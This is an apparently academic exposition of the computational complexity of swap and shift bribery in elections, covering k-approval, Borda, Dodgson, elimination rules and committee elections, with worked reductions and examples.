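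An algorithm can solve swap bribery by checking every possible collection of n votes to see whether p wins, computing the lowest cost of reaching each collection in which p does, and choosing the cheapest. A collection is determined by how many voters submit each of the m! rankings, and Elkind and colleagues bound the number of collections by n^(m!), which is polynomial in n if m is fixed. The method works for any anonymous voting rule (one whose result does not depend on who cast which vote) that has a polynomial-time procedure for finding the winners.

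Anonymity lets the algorithm ignore the order of the votes. Five voters and four candidates allow 24⁵ = 7,962,624 ordered lists of votes but only 98,280 unordered collections. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of voters, while the number of collections grows only polynomially. But the polynomial is too large to be practical, as 100 voters and four candidates give about 5 × 10²⁴ collections. Later researchers found much faster algorithms for elections with few candidates.

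### Incomplete rankings and free swaps

Swap bribery also includes the possible winner problem as a special case. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) considers partial votes, which order some pairs of candidates and leave others open. A partial vote must be consistent, so a voter who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. The possible winner problem is to decide whether all the partial votes can be completed so that p wins.

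Elkind and colleagues reduce this problem to swap bribery for every voting rule. For each partial vote, the reduction chooses any complete ranking that agrees with it. It builds this ranking from the top down, each time adding a candidate whom the voter has not placed below any remaining candidate. It sets the budget to 0 and the price of a swap to 1 if the voter has settled the order of the two candidates, or 0 if not.

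The formula for inverted pairs implies that the cost of changing the chosen ranking into another ranking w is the number of settled pairs that the two rankings order differently. The chosen ranking agrees with the partial vote on all settled pairs, so w is free if and only if it also agrees with the partial vote on those pairs. The free rankings are therefore exactly the completions of the partial vote, and a bribery of cost 0 can make p win if and only if some completion does. The formula also implies that every completion can be reached by free swaps alone.

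Under Borda, suppose v1 to v4 vote as before but v5 has said only that a belongs below b and below c. The first four votes give a 9 points, b 8, p 6 and c 1. The reduction can start v5 from b > c > a > p, with a price of 1 for swapping b with a or c with a, and 0 for every other swap. The briber can then move p to the top and swap b with c for free, which produces p > c > b > a. Candidates a, b and p tie with 9 points each, so p is a possible winner. If v5 had also put b above c, swapping them would cost 1 and p could not win, because p needs first place to reach 9 points and b would then be second, with 10 points in total.

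Dorn and Schlotter point out that swap bribery with budget 0, and with every price either 0 or some fixed positive amount, is equivalent to the possible winner problem. With no money, the briber must preserve the order of every pair that has a positive price. Those orders, and any others they imply by transitivity, form a partial vote, and its completions are the rankings the briber can reach.

Any hardness result for possible winners therefore carries over to swap bribery. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) shows that the possible winner problem is NP-complete for some scoring rules, as well as for Copeland and maximin, and identifies a subtle mistake in Konczak and Lang's earlier proofs that it was easy for all scoring rules. *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* (2011) completes a proof that plurality and veto are the only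 easy cases among the pure scoring rules, a broad class that includes Borda and k-approval. The reduction to swap bribery relies on voters who make some swaps for free, so it doesn't show how hard bribery is when every swap costs money.

Manipulation is the special case of the possible winner problem in which the manipulators' votes are blank and all other votes are complete. In the corresponding swap bribery, every swap in a manipulator's vote is free and every swap in any other vote costs 1, so manipulation reduces to swap bribery under every voting rule. Unless P equals NP, manipulation does not always reduce to bribery in which every voter costs the same, because under Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's artificial rule manipulation is NP-complete and bribery is in P. Swap bribery is NP-hard under that rule.

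### The Dodgson score

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a voting rule based on swaps more than a century before anyone put prices on them. His rule chooses the winner by Dodgson score, which is the smallest number of swaps that makes a candidate a Condorcet winner. This score equals the cost of the cheapest swap bribery under Condorcet voting when every swap costs 1.

In the five-voter election, p loses to b by 3 to 2 and to a by 4 to 1, so p needs one more vote against b and two more against a. Each swap changes the order of only one pair in one vote, so p's score is at least 3. It is exactly 3, because moving p past b and a in v1 and past a in v2 takes three swaps, after which p beats every rival by 3 to 2. Candidate b is already the Condorcet winner and has score 0. Candidate a has score 1, because one swap with b in v3 is enough, and c has score 6.

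As with Borda at unit prices, only upward moves of the preferred candidate p matter. Making p pass a rival who stands j places higher in a vote takes at least j swaps in that vote, and with j swaps the briber can move p straight up past that rival and everyone in between.

Some researchers count the swaps p needs to beat or tie every rival, rather than to beat every rival. The two scores are the same when the number of voters is odd, because no contest can end in a tie, but they can differ considerably when it is even. *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule* gives the example of two voters who both rank a > b > c. Candidate c needs four swaps to beat both rivals but only two to tie with them, since moving c to the top of one vote is enough.

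Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether a candidate's Dodgson score is at most k is NP-complete. Swap bribery under Condorcet voting is therefore NP-complete even when every swap costs 1, so the hardness does not require free swaps or prices that differ between voters.

Finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is probably harder still. A list of k swaps proves that a candidate's score is at most k, but proving that the candidate wins also requires showing that no rival has a lower score, and nobody knows a short proof of that. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe prove in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that the problem is complete for parallel access to NP. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can submit one batch of questions about an NP problem and receive all the answers at once.

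For Dodgson's rule, the algorithm checks for each candidate and each k whether the score is at most k. With n voters and m candidates, no score exceeds n(m − 1), because that many swaps are enough to put a candidate on top of every vote, so 60 checks are enough for the five-voter election. Condorcet voting is anonymous and easy to count, so when the number of candidates is fixed, the matching algorithm can, at least in theory, compute every Dodgson score in polynomial time.

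## For which voting rules and prices swap bribery is hard

When the number of candidates is not fixed, the matching algorithm has too many collections of votes to check, and the difficulty of swap bribery depends on the voting rule and the prices. The k-approval rules illustrate this well because they differ only in how many candidates each voter approves. Elkind and colleagues analyzed them according to the size of k.

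### From plurality to 3-approval

Swap bribery is in P for plurality and veto. Under plurality, only the top of each ranking matters. The cheapest way to put a candidate x on top of a vote is to move x up past everyone ranked higher, so the cost is the sum of the prices of those swaps. Each voter therefore has one price for each possible new favourite, and Faliszewski's algorithm for nonuniform bribery can take these prices as input. Veto works the same way, with one price for moving each candidate down to last place.

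For every fixed k of at least 3, the problem is NP-complete, even if every price is 0, 1 or 2. Elkind and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which asks whether K of the given triples cover all 3K elements. The elements become candidates, alongside p and a supply of dummy candidates who only fill places. For 3-approval, the construction has four steps:

1. Each triple {x, y, z} becomes a voter with the ranking x > y > z > d > e > f > … > p, where d, e and f are dummies who appear near the top of no other triple's vote.
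2. This voter charges 1 for swapping z with d, nothing for the other eight swaps between one of x, y, z and one of d, e, f, and 2 for any other swap.
3. Let T be the largest number of points any candidate gets from these voters. Additional voters, who charge 2 for every swap, bring each element to T + 1 points and p to T. No dummy has more than one point.
4. The budget is K.

In a triple's vote, z and d are at first the only neighbours whom the briber can swap for less than 2. Swapping them costs 1 and makes the free swaps possible, so the three dummies can then move above x, y and z. This takes a point from each of the three elements for a total of 1. Any other way of taking a point from an element costs at least 2.

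The briber cannot afford to buy p another point, because p is last in every vote where it is not already approved and would have to pass more than K candidates to gain one. So p stays at T points, and each of the 3K elements has to lose a point. With a budget of K, the briber can remove 3K points only by spending it on K triples, and every element loses a point only if those triples form an exact cover.

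In the earlier instance, the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}, so K = 2. Element 5 appears in three triples, more than any other element, so T = 3. The additional voters bring each element to 4 points and p to 3. Paying 1 each to the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} leaves all six elements tied with p at 3 points. Paying the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 5} instead takes two points from element 2 but none from element 6, so element 6 still beats p by 4 points to 3. For larger k, the reduction puts k − 3 more dummies at the top of every vote and makes them too expensive to move.

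This reduction does not work for 2-approval, because a vote with only two approved places could represent only a pair of elements, and covering a set exactly with pairs is a matching problem, which is in P. However, Betzler and Dorn (2009) proved in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* that the possible winner problem is NP-complete for 2-approval. Earlier proofs had covered only scoring rules with several successive drops in the points, or k-approval with k as part of the input. Since possible winner reduces to swap bribery with budget 0, swap bribery under 2-approval is NP-complete too.

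### Few voters and many approvals

The reductions for fixed k need many voters. If both k and the number of voters n are constant, the briber can try every way of choosing k approved candidates for each voter. For a given choice, the cheapest new ranking moves the chosen candidates to the top and keeps the old order within each group, chosen and unchosen. With m candidates there are C(m, k)ⁿ combinations to check, where C(m, k) is the number of sets of k candidates. This is polynomial in m for constant k and n. Under 2-approval, the five-voter election has 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. With three judges who each approve three of 20 candidates, there are already about 1.5 billion.

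If k is part of the input, swap bribery under k-approval is NP-complete even for a single voter. With one voter, every approved candidate ties for first place, so the briber's preferred candidate p only has to reach one of the top k places. If the budget is 0 and every price is 0 or 1, this is easy to check, because the briber can move p to just below the candidates who must stay above p. The problem becomes hard when the briber has money to spend and must choose which candidates to move out of p's way first.

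Elkind and colleagues reduce from Balanced Biclique, an NP-complete problem about a network with N points on each of two sides, U and W, and links only between the sides. The question is whether some K points of U all have links to the same K points of W. The 2N points become candidates, and the single voter ranks all of U first, then all of W, and p last. The prices are as follows:

| Swap | Price |
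|---|---|
| Two members of U, or two members of W | 0 |
| A member of U with a member of W, if a link joins them | 0 |
| A member of U with a member of W, if no link joins them | N − K + 1 |
| A member of U with p | 0 |
| A member of W with p | 1 |

The voter approves N + 1 candidates, and the budget is N − K. To climb from place 2N + 1 to place N + 1, p must pass at least N candidates. The budget lets p pass at most N − K members of W, so p must pass at least K members of U, and at least K members of W must remain above p. Those members of W started below all of U and end above every member of U that p passed, so the briber has swapped every pair between these two groups. The budget allows this only if a link joins each pair, so the two groups contain a biclique of the required size.

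Suppose N = 3 and K = 2, with u1 and u2 each linked to both w1 and w2, and u3 linked to w3. The voter approves four candidates, and the budget is 1. Free swaps turn u1 > u2 > u3 > w1 > w2 > w3 > p into u3 > w1 > w2 > u1 > u2 > w3 > p. The briber then pays 1 to move p past w3, and p passes u2 and u1 for free to reach fourth place. Without the link between u2 and w2, swapping those two would cost 2, and no bribery within the budget would work.

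### One price or two

Both reductions rely heavily on free swaps. Dorn and Schlotter studied k-approval when every swap has a nonzero price. If every swap costs 1, minimum-cost flow solves the problem in polynomial time, even when k is part of the input.

Their algorithm tries each possible final score s for p. The network carries nk units of flow, one for each point that the n voters award. A unit starts with a candidate in one of a vote's top k places. It can stay with that candidate for free or move to a candidate outside the top k, at a cost equal to the difference between the two candidates' places in the original ranking. No candidate can receive more than one unit from the same vote or more than s units in total. All units that do not go to p pass through one final edge of capacity nk − s, so a flow of nk units must give p exactly s points.

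The network gives the right costs because, at unit prices, the cost of changing the approved set in a vote depends only on the positions of the candidates who enter and leave it. Suppose a voter with the ranking a > b > c > d stops approving of a and b and approves of c and d instead. This takes (3 + 4) − (1 + 2) = 4 swaps. The flow has the same total cost whether a's point goes to c and b's to d (2 + 2) or a's point goes to d and b's to c (3 + 1).

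In the five-voter election under 2-approval, the voters give out ten points. With s = 2, the other three candidates could hold at most two points each, which accounts for only six of the remaining eight, so s = 2 is impossible. With s = 3, the cheapest flow moves one point in v1 from b, ranked second, to p, ranked third, at a cost of 1. Then a, b and p tie with three points each.

Two different swap prices are enough to make swap bribery NP-complete for 2-approval. Dorn and Schlotter prove this when every swap costs either 1 or 1 + ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

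Their reduction uses votes that begin w > x > y > z, in which swapping w with x or y with z costs 1 + ε and every other swap costs 1. The voter approves of w and x. There are three ways to move points that matter here:

| Points that move | Swaps needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| From w to y only | w with x, w with y | 2 + ε |
| From x to z only | y with z, x with z | 2 + ε |
| From w to y and from x to z | w and x each with y and z | 4 |

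When both points move, w stays above x and y stays above z, so the briber avoids both expensive swaps. The budget equals the smallest number of swaps that any successful bribery needs, so the briber cannot afford even one swap at 1 + ε and must move the two points together. If every swap cost 1, the briber could move either point alone for 2.

Dorn and Schlotter use these pairs of moves to encode a version of Clique. The vertices of a network fall into q colour classes, and the question is whether one can choose a vertex from each class so that every two chosen vertices are linked. In the election, q² candidates each have one point too many for p to win. The only candidate who can take all these surplus points is r, who starts with none. Each class has q of the surplus points, and each of these points must pass through candidates who represent a vertex of that class to reach r.

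One group of votes allows the second surplus point of a class to pass through a vertex only together with the first, the third only together with the second, and so on, so all q surplus points of a class must use the same vertex. Another group is for checking the links. It has a vote for each linked pair of vertices from different classes, and this vote moves one surplus point from each of the two vertices at the same time. If two chosen vertices are not linked, they have no such vote. The budget of q³ + 10q² is enough exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique. Because the budget depends only on q, the problem is also W[1]-hard with respect to the budget.

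Swap bribery remains hard when the price of a swap depends only on the two candidates' places in the original ranking. Koutecký and colleagues show this by adapting the reduction. In the special votes, it is enough to charge 2 for swapping the candidates originally ranked first and second, or third and any lower place, and 1 for every other swap. They add dummy candidates at the top to cover larger k, which proves the problem NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 2.

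For fixed k, however, the hardness of swap bribery under k-approval depends on voters being indivisible. In the continuum model of Koutecký and colleagues, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every fixed k and arbitrary prices. Only C(m, k) new rankings need considering for each group of identical voters, one for each set of approved candidates, and a linear program can divide the group among them. The hardness reductions rely on each voter having to take a single ranking.

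### Borda, Copeland and maximin

Swap bribery is also NP-complete for Borda, Copeland and maximin, again through the possible winner problem and its free swaps.

Swap bribery for Borda is hard even without free swaps. Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rey (2019) prove in *Generalized Distance Bribery* that it is NP-complete when every swap costs 1 for every voter, whereas swap bribery for k-approval becomes easy when the prices are equal. Under Borda, every swap changes the scores, and moving p past several rivals takes a point from each of them.

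For Copeland and maximin, Elkind and colleagues also prove hardness when the briber moves only p, but their proofs still use free swaps, because voters charge for moving p up by the first position and nothing for the next few. A model that limits how far each voter will go provides evidence that free swaps are not the main source of difficulty. *Local Distance Constrained Bribery in Voting* (2019) shows that, under maximin and under Copeland for every α from 0 to 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether p can win if each voter accepts at most one swap. This result requires neither prices nor a total budget, so the briber only has to choose which neighbouring candidates to swap in each vote.

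Under k-approval, the complexity also depends on how many swaps each voter accepts. Dey (2019), in *Local Distance Restricted Bribery in Voting*, finds that the problem is in P when each voter accepts one swap, but NP-complete for fixed k ≥ 2 when each accepts two. With one swap, the briber can change whom a voter approves only by exchanging the candidates in places k and k + 1. With two, the briber has to choose between transfers of approval that exclude one another. A limit on the total number of swaps, as in Dorn and Schlotter's unit-price problem, does not create this conflict within a vote.

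Elkind and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of swap bribery to the requirement that a bribed vote still be a ranking. They report that microbribery, which allows cyclic preferences, is in P for Borda, maximin, and Copeland with α = 0 or α = 1.

Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some candidate has a majority. Swap bribery under this rule is NP-complete with arbitrary prices, but Koutecký and colleagues still listed the unit-price case as open in August 2026.

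### Prices based on distance

Baumeister and colleagues treat the budget as a limit on the total distance between the old votes and the new ones. One such distance is the number of swaps, and another is the footrule distance, which adds up how many places each candidate moves. Changing a > b > p > c to c > b > p > a takes five swaps, but the footrule distance is 6 because a and c each move three places.

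In another pricing scheme, each voter gives every candidate a weight, and swapping two candidates costs the product of their weights. A voter with strong views about candidate *a* might give that candidate a weight of 3 and every other candidate a weight of 1. Every swap involving *a* then costs 3, and every other swap costs 1. The footrule distance has a similar weighted version.

Under both weighted distances, bribery is in P for plurality and veto and NP-complete for all other pure scoring rules. The same rules are easy and hard for the possible winner problem, but this result doesn't follow from that one, because weights cannot reproduce an arbitrary incomplete ranking. If swapping x with y is free, at least one of them has weight 0, and that candidate can also pass everyone else for free. Possible winner reductions often need x and y to be interchangeable while both have a fixed order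 relative to other candidates. The hardness therefore persists under much more restricted prices and, for the swap distance, even if all voters assign the same weights.

At unit prices the division is different:

| Rule | Every swap costs 1 | Products of weights | Arbitrary swap prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P | P |
| Veto | P | P | P |
| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
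| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under the rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0), a candidate's score is the sum of their plurality and veto scores. Swap bribery is easy for plurality and for veto with arbitrary prices, but it is hard for this combined rule even with unit prices, because a change at the top of a vote can make a change at the bottom cheaper.

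Suppose a vote has the form u > … > s > p > d. Moving p to the top takes m − 2 swaps, where m is the number of candidates. Moving s to the bottom takes two swaps if p stays where it is, but only one if p has already moved up, so both changes together take m − 1 swaps instead of m. Baumeister and colleagues reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets and use three votes for each triple. With 2m − 1 swaps, the briber can raise p to the top of two votes, take a point from each of the candidates for the triple's three elements, and use the saving in swaps at the bottom to keep the other candidates' scores within bounds. The budget allows this for exactly as many triples as an exact cover needs.

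Savings of this kind also appear in the k-approval reductions. In the exact-cover construction, a payment of 1 removes three points, and in Dorn and Schlotter's votes, making two transfers together avoids the expensive swaps that either would need alone. Unit-price k-approval has no such savings, so a flow network can model the cost of each point separately.

### Moving the votes towards a target ranking

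Some groups want a collective ranking instead of a single winner. Kemeny's rule, from 1959, chooses a ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates they order differently. In *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, Jain and Thakur (2026) study a briber who wants to bring the total distance between a target ranking X and the votes down to some number t. Each voter has one price per swap, whichever candidates are involved.

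This problem is in P. As long as a vote differs from X, some swap reduces its distance from X by 1, and no swap reduces it by more, so the briber only has to decide how many swaps to buy from each voter. Jain and Thakur find the cheapest combination by dynamic programming. Since every useful swap has the same effect, buying them from the cheapest voters first also works.

In the five-voter election, let X be the ranking p > b > a > c. Its distances to the five votes are 3, 2, 3, 0 and 4, which total 12. If every swap costs 1 and the briber wants to reduce the total to 9, any three swaps that each move a vote closer to X are enough. For example, the briber can change v2 to X with two swaps and move v1 closer to X with one.

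Reaching that total does not ensure that X becomes the Kemeny ranking. If the briber swaps b and p in v1, X and b > a > p > c tie for the smallest total distance, at 9. If the briber swaps a and b in v1 instead, X still has a total distance of 9, but b > a > p > c has a total of 7 and remains the Kemeny ranking. Both briberies cost 3 and achieve the goal that Jain and Thakur set, but only the first gives p a tie for first place.

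To make X the Kemeny ranking, the briber has to ensure that none of the other m! − 1 rankings is closer to the votes. Even checking this for given votes is coNP-complete. Jain and Thakur list the exact complexity of swap bribery as open, both for making X the Kemeny ranking and for putting a given candidate at the top of it. Bribery to elect a candidate is at least as hard as deciding whether that candidate wins, because the two problems are the same when the budget is 0. Koutecký and colleagues point out that bribery under Kemeny's rule is therefore hard for parallel access to NP, the class that also describes the complexity of finding Dodgson winners, and that it remains hard in the continuum model.

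## Shift bribery: moving only the preferred candidate

In shift bribery, the briber may move the preferred candidate p up in a voter's ranking but may not change the order of the other candidates. Elkind and colleagues introduced both swap bribery and this special case of it with election campaigns in mind. A campaign can spend money telling voters why p is good, but people may think it unethical for the campaign to pay to promote someone else.

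Each voter has a price function ρ, where ρ(i) is the price of moving p up by i places in that voter's ranking. We have ρ(0) = 0, moving p further never costs less, and ρ(i) is infinite if fewer than i candidates are ranked above p. The question is whether the briber can choose how far to move p up in each vote so that p wins and the total price is at most B.

Suppose v3, who ranks b > a > c > p, asks for 2, 3 and 7 to move p up by one, two and three places. The equivalent swap prices are 2 for swapping c with p, 3 − 2 = 1 for swapping a with p, and 7 − 3 = 4 for swapping b with p. Every other swap costs B + 1, which the briber cannot afford. This conversion works for any price function ρ because ρ never decreases, so no swap price is negative. Shift bribery is therefore a special case of swap bribery under every voting rule.

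The restriction can make a bribery more expensive. In the earlier 2-approval example, where v1 charged 10 for swapping b with p, a swap briber could avoid that swap and pay only 2, but a shift briber has to pay the 10.

The model also fits settings where nobody takes a bribe. Bredereck and colleagues mention Formula 1, where each race produces a ranking of the drivers and a slightly modified Borda rule combines these rankings. The races correspond to the voters, and the extra training a driver needs to place higher on a circuit corresponds to the bribe.

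### One useful move under k-approval

Under k-approval, p gains a point by entering the top k places and nothing by rising further. The briber therefore either leaves a vote unchanged or moves p up to exactly place k, which pushes the candidate there down to place k + 1 and takes away that candidate's point. So each vote with p below place k has only one relevant price.

The algorithm for $Bribery under plurality, which tries every possible final score r for p, now works almost unchanged. To take points from a rival, it buys the cheapest votes that rank that rival in place k and p lower.

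In the five-voter election under 2-approval, b has 4 points, a has 3, p has 2 and c has 1. Voters v2 and v4 already approve of p. Suppose that moving p up to second place costs 6 in v1, 2 in v3 and 1 in v5. If p is to finish with r = 3 points, b has to lose a point, and only v1 has b in second place, so the briber pays 6 to move p up there. If p is to finish with r = 4 points, b can keep all its points. The briber pays 3 to move p up in v3 and v5, and p ties with b at 4.

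This method runs in polynomial time even when k is part of the input. Swap bribery is NP-complete under 2-approval, so shift bribery is strictly easier unless P equals NP. Even with a single voter, swap bribery is NP-complete if k is part of the input, whereas a shift briber only has to look up one price.

Shift bribery is also in P for Bucklin's rule, which extends the count by one place per round until someone has a majority. Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind (2015) proved this in *Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules*, along with the same result for fallback voting. In fallback voting, voters rank only the candidates they approve of, and the most-approved candidate wins if the Bucklin count produces no majority. If p is to win a Bucklin election in round ℓ, only two new positions for p are useful in each vote. Moving p to place ℓ gives p a point in that round, and moving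 p to place ℓ − 1 can also stop a rival from reaching a majority one round earlier.

### Why Borda is hard

Under Borda, the outcome depends on which candidates p passes as well as how many. Elkind and colleagues prove that shift bribery is NP-complete for this rule. The reduction from possible winner relies on free swaps among p's rivals, which shift bribery does not allow, so they reduce directly from Exact Cover by 3-Sets.

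Take an instance with 3K elements and M triples. The candidates are p and the elements, and there are 2M + 2 voters:

1. For each triple, one voter ranks its three elements first, then p, then the other elements.
2. For each triple, a partner has the reverse of that ranking.
3. One last voter ranks all the elements in some order and then p. Another ranks the elements in the opposite order and then p.

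Each voter in the first group charges 1 for moving p up, whether by one, two or three places. Every other voter charges K + 1 for any move, and the budget is K.

A candidate with j others below it in a vote has 3K − j below it in the reversed vote. Each pair of partners therefore gives every candidate 3K points, so all the pairs together give every candidate L = 3KM points. The last two voters give p no points. An element in place j of one of these votes is in place 3K + 1 − j of the other, so it receives (3K + 1 − j) + j = 3K + 1 points from the two. Therefore p starts with L points and every element starts with L + 3K + 1.

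The briber can afford to change at most K votes, all from the first group, and p can gain at most three points in each. A gain of 3K points still leaves p one point behind any element that loses none, so each of the 3K elements must lose at least one point. An element loses a point only when p passes it, and p can pass elements at most 3K times in K votes. So p must reach the top of all K votes and pass every element exactly once, which means that the K triples form an exact cover. Conversely, if an exact cover exists, bribing its voters brings p up and every element down to L + 3K, so all the candidates tie for first place.

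The instance from earlier sections has K = 2 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. The voter for {1, 2, 3} ranks 1 > 2 > 3 > p > 4 > 5 > 6, and the partner ranks 6 > 5 > 4 > p > 3 > 2 > 1. With ten voters and seven candidates, p starts with 24 points and each element with 31.

| Voters the briber pays | p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
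| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 5} | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 31 |

In the last row p passes element 2 twice and never passes element 6, which wins.

Shift bribery is also NP-complete for maximin, and for Copeland with every rational α from 0 to 1. The maximin proof adds two candidates, t and w. The voter for each triple now ranks t first, then the triple's three elements, p, the other elements and w, and again charges 1 for any upward move of p. Each of these votes is paired with its reverse, so the two cancel in every head-to-head contest. The remaining voters put w in the lead with a score that no shift within the budget can lower. To catch w, p needs K more votes against t and one more against each element. Since t is at the top of every triple's vote, p must rise to the top of K of these votes, and they give p the extra vote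 against every element only if their triples form an exact cover. For Copeland, Elkind and colleagues reuse the reduction for ordinary bribery and let the bribable voters move p to the top for the price of moving it up one place.

### Families of prices

All three proofs depend on voters who charge the same for moving p one place as for moving p to the top. Bredereck and colleagues call such prices all-or-nothing. They distinguish them from three other families:

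| Family | Condition | Example: one, two and three places |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every place costs 1 for every voter | 1, 2, 3 |
| Convex | Each further place costs at least as much as the one before | 1, 3, 6 |
| All-or-nothing | Any move costs a fixed amount, which may differ between voters | 4, 4, 4 |
| Sortable | If one of two voters with the same ranking asks more for i places, that voter also asks more for i + 1 | 1, 3, 6 and 2, 4, 7 |

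Prices are sortable if voters with the same ranking can be ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and the same order holds however far the preferred candidate is moved up. Unit prices are both convex and sortable. All-or-nothing prices are always sortable, but some convex prices are not. For example, if one voter charges 1 for one place and 5 in total for two, and another with the same ranking charges 2 for one place and 4 in total for two, the first is cheaper for one place and the second is cheaper for two.

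For a campaign, I find convex prices more plausible than all-or-nothing ones, since a voter who will move p up one place after a short conversation may need much more persuasion to put p first. But the problem is hard even without all-or-nothing prices. Under Borda with unit prices, a swap briber never needs to move anyone but p, so Baumeister and colleagues' proof that unit-price swap bribery is NP-complete also covers shift bribery. For maximin and Copeland, Bredereck and colleagues show that shift bribery with unit prices is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of voters bribed. It has no polynomial-time algorithm unless FPT equals W[2], since such an algorithm would make the problem FPT for every parameter. The price family does affect some results for other parameters, though, such as the budget.

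### Rules that eliminate candidates in rounds

Shift bribery is easy under plurality, but it becomes hard when an election uses plurality scores to eliminate candidates in rounds. Under Hare's rule, which Australia and Ireland use in some form, each round eliminates the candidates with the fewest first places, and their supporters' votes pass to the next remaining candidate. Coombs's rule does the same with veto scores. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidates with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's eliminates everyone below the average Borda score.

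In *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections* (2018), Maushagen, Neveling and colleagues proved that shift bribery is NP-complete for these four rules, plurality with a runoff, and iterated plurality, which keeps only the candidates with the highest plurality score in each round. The results hold both for making p win and for making p lose. A longer version of the article, included in Selker's *Voting and Judgment Aggregation* (2021), adds two similar rules based on veto and covers both the unique-winner and nonunique-winner models.

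The reduction for Hare assumes that every element belongs to exactly three triples. Adding {2, 3, 6} and {1, 3, 4} to the earlier instance achieves this. Every element and every triple now becomes a candidate, and there are 51 voters:

- For each triple, three voters rank it first and one of its elements second, with a different element in each vote.
- For each triple, one voter ranks it first and p second.
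- For each element, four voters rank it first.
- Three voters rank p first.

In the first and third groups, the remaining elements come next, in numerical order. The briber has a budget of 2 and can afford only to move p past a triple in votes of the second group, at a price of 1 per vote.

Before any bribe, p has 3 first places and every other candidate has 4, so p is eliminated first. If the briber pays the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, p has 5 first places, and those two triples drop to 3 and are eliminated. Each element gains one vote from them, which brings it to 5, while the other four triples have 4 and are eliminated next. Now p has 9 first places and each element has 7, so all the elements are eliminated together and p wins.

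If the briber pays the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 5} instead, the count goes as follows:

| Round | p | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 (each) | 6 | Paid triples (each) | Other triples (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | out | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 7 | out | out | out |
| 4 | 9 | 42 | out | out | out | out | out |

Element 6 inherits no votes in the second round and is eliminated early. All its votes pass to element 1, which survives the next round and then collects the other elements' votes. For p to win, the briber has to help every element equally, so that none is eliminated before the others. Such effects also make these rules nonmonotonic, meaning that p can lose because a voter moved p up.

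*Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections* (Zhou and Guo, 2020) shows that shift bribery under the Hare, Coombs, Baldwin and Nanson rules is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of swaps, even at unit prices.

### Committees and coalitions

In a committee election, k candidates win seats, and the briber wants p to be in at least one winning committee. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues studied this problem for several voting rules in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* (2016). The simplest rules elect the k candidates with the highest plurality scores (SNTV), k-approval scores (Bloc) or Borda scores (k-Borda).

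Shift bribery is in P for SNTV and Bloc with any prices. As before, the algorithm fixes p's final score r. Up to k − 1 rivals may now stay ahead of p, so the algorithm computes the cost of lowering each rival above r to r and leaves the k − 1 most expensive alone. It can compute these costs separately because each purchased vote takes a point from only one rival.

Borda shift bribery with a single winner is FPT in the number of places p moves, because t moves can lower the scores of at most t rivals and p has to catch up with every rival. Under k-Borda, which elects a committee, the problem is W[1]-hard for the same parameter, even with unit prices, because p can win with many rivals still ahead and it is hard to choose which ones to overtake.

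The proof reduces from Clique. To test whether a network of n nodes contains three that are all linked to one another, the reduction makes each node a candidate and sets the committee size to n − 2. Each link becomes a voter who ranks its two endpoints first, then 27 dummy candidates, then p. Moving p to the top of such a vote costs 29, and the budget of 87 covers three votes. Other voters ensure that p starts 89 points behind every node. Moving p to the top of three votes gains it 87 points, and a node loses one point each time p passes it. To win a seat, p has to catch three nodes, so each of those three must lose 2 points. Three links have only six endpoints, counting repeats, so this happens exactly when the links form a triangle.

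The Chamberlin–Courant rules assign each voter the committee member that voter ranks highest, and elect the committee whose members get the most points from the voters they represent. Finding a winning committee under these rules is NP-hard, so shift bribery is NP-hard even with a budget of 0.

In parliamentary elections, the briber may care more about a coalition than about any single party. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) extended shift bribery to this case by letting the briber move any of the coalition's parties up. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study the problem where each voter votes for their top-ranked party and the briber wants the coalition to reach a given share of the votes that count. They show that this problem is in P when parties don't need a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament, but NP-hard when they do.

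Barr and colleagues give an example with 75 voters and a 15% threshold, so a party needs 12 votes for its votes to count. Coalition parties A and B have 20 and 10 votes, and opposition parties X and Y have 25 and 20. B is below the threshold, so the coalition has 20 of the 65 votes that count, or 31%. If two X voters put A first, the coalition's share rises to 22 of 65, or 34%. If they put B first instead, B reaches the threshold and the coalition has 32 of 75, or 43%. The value of one vote for B therefore depends on how many others the briber buys.

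### Voters who influence one another

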